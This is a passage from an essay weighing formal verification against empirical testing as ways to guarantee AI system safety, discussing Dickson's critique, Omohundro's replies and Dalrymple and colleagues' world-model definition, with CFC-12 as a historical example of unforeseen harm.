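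One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. The commenter argued that proving a machine can't produce certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a fair defence of a narrower guarantee, but someone would have to list the pathogens, and the guarantee wouldn't cover new ones.

Dickson also criticised Steve Omohundro's work with the physicist Max Tegmark. Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, pointing out that developers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This also answers much of Jilk's argument from Rice's theorem. Omohundro added that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life, and that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce.

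But making proofs easier to produce mainly improves the verifier, and Dickson had accepted that AI would help there. Knowing the fundamental laws of physics isn't enough either. Another commenter argued that nobody could use those laws to predict in detail how water freezes without any observations of ice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, since this also depends on facts about human cells.

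Another reply to Omohundro concerned indirect harm. A programmer can prove that software never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests would require describing all the other systems it might affect. Omohundro then explained that his aim was to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that a specified class of attackers can't obtain a cryptographic key. That goal is more realistic and no longer requires a guarantee about all consequences.

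### Which claim survives

Neither testing nor proof can certify that a system is safe without qualification. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification. In 1930, a chemist could have written a specification about fire and poisoning, modelled a kitchen and correctly proved that CFC-12 met the specification. Like the tests of CFC-12, the proof would have left out the chemical's effect on the ozone layer.

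Even when consequences are open-ended, tests can support a claim such as "under these conditions, this version causes this kind of injury less than once in 100,000 hours". Regulators can act on such a claim, but requiring more hours of the same test won't extend it to every kind of harm.

The effects a test leaves out matter more for some systems than for others. If ten slow robots work in one warehouse with familiar materials and cannot reach anything dangerous, any harm the testers did not list will probably be limited, and people can stop the trial. If millions of machines release a long-lasting substance, a trial that finds no harm is much weaker evidence of safety, because the harm may become visible only after the substance has spread.
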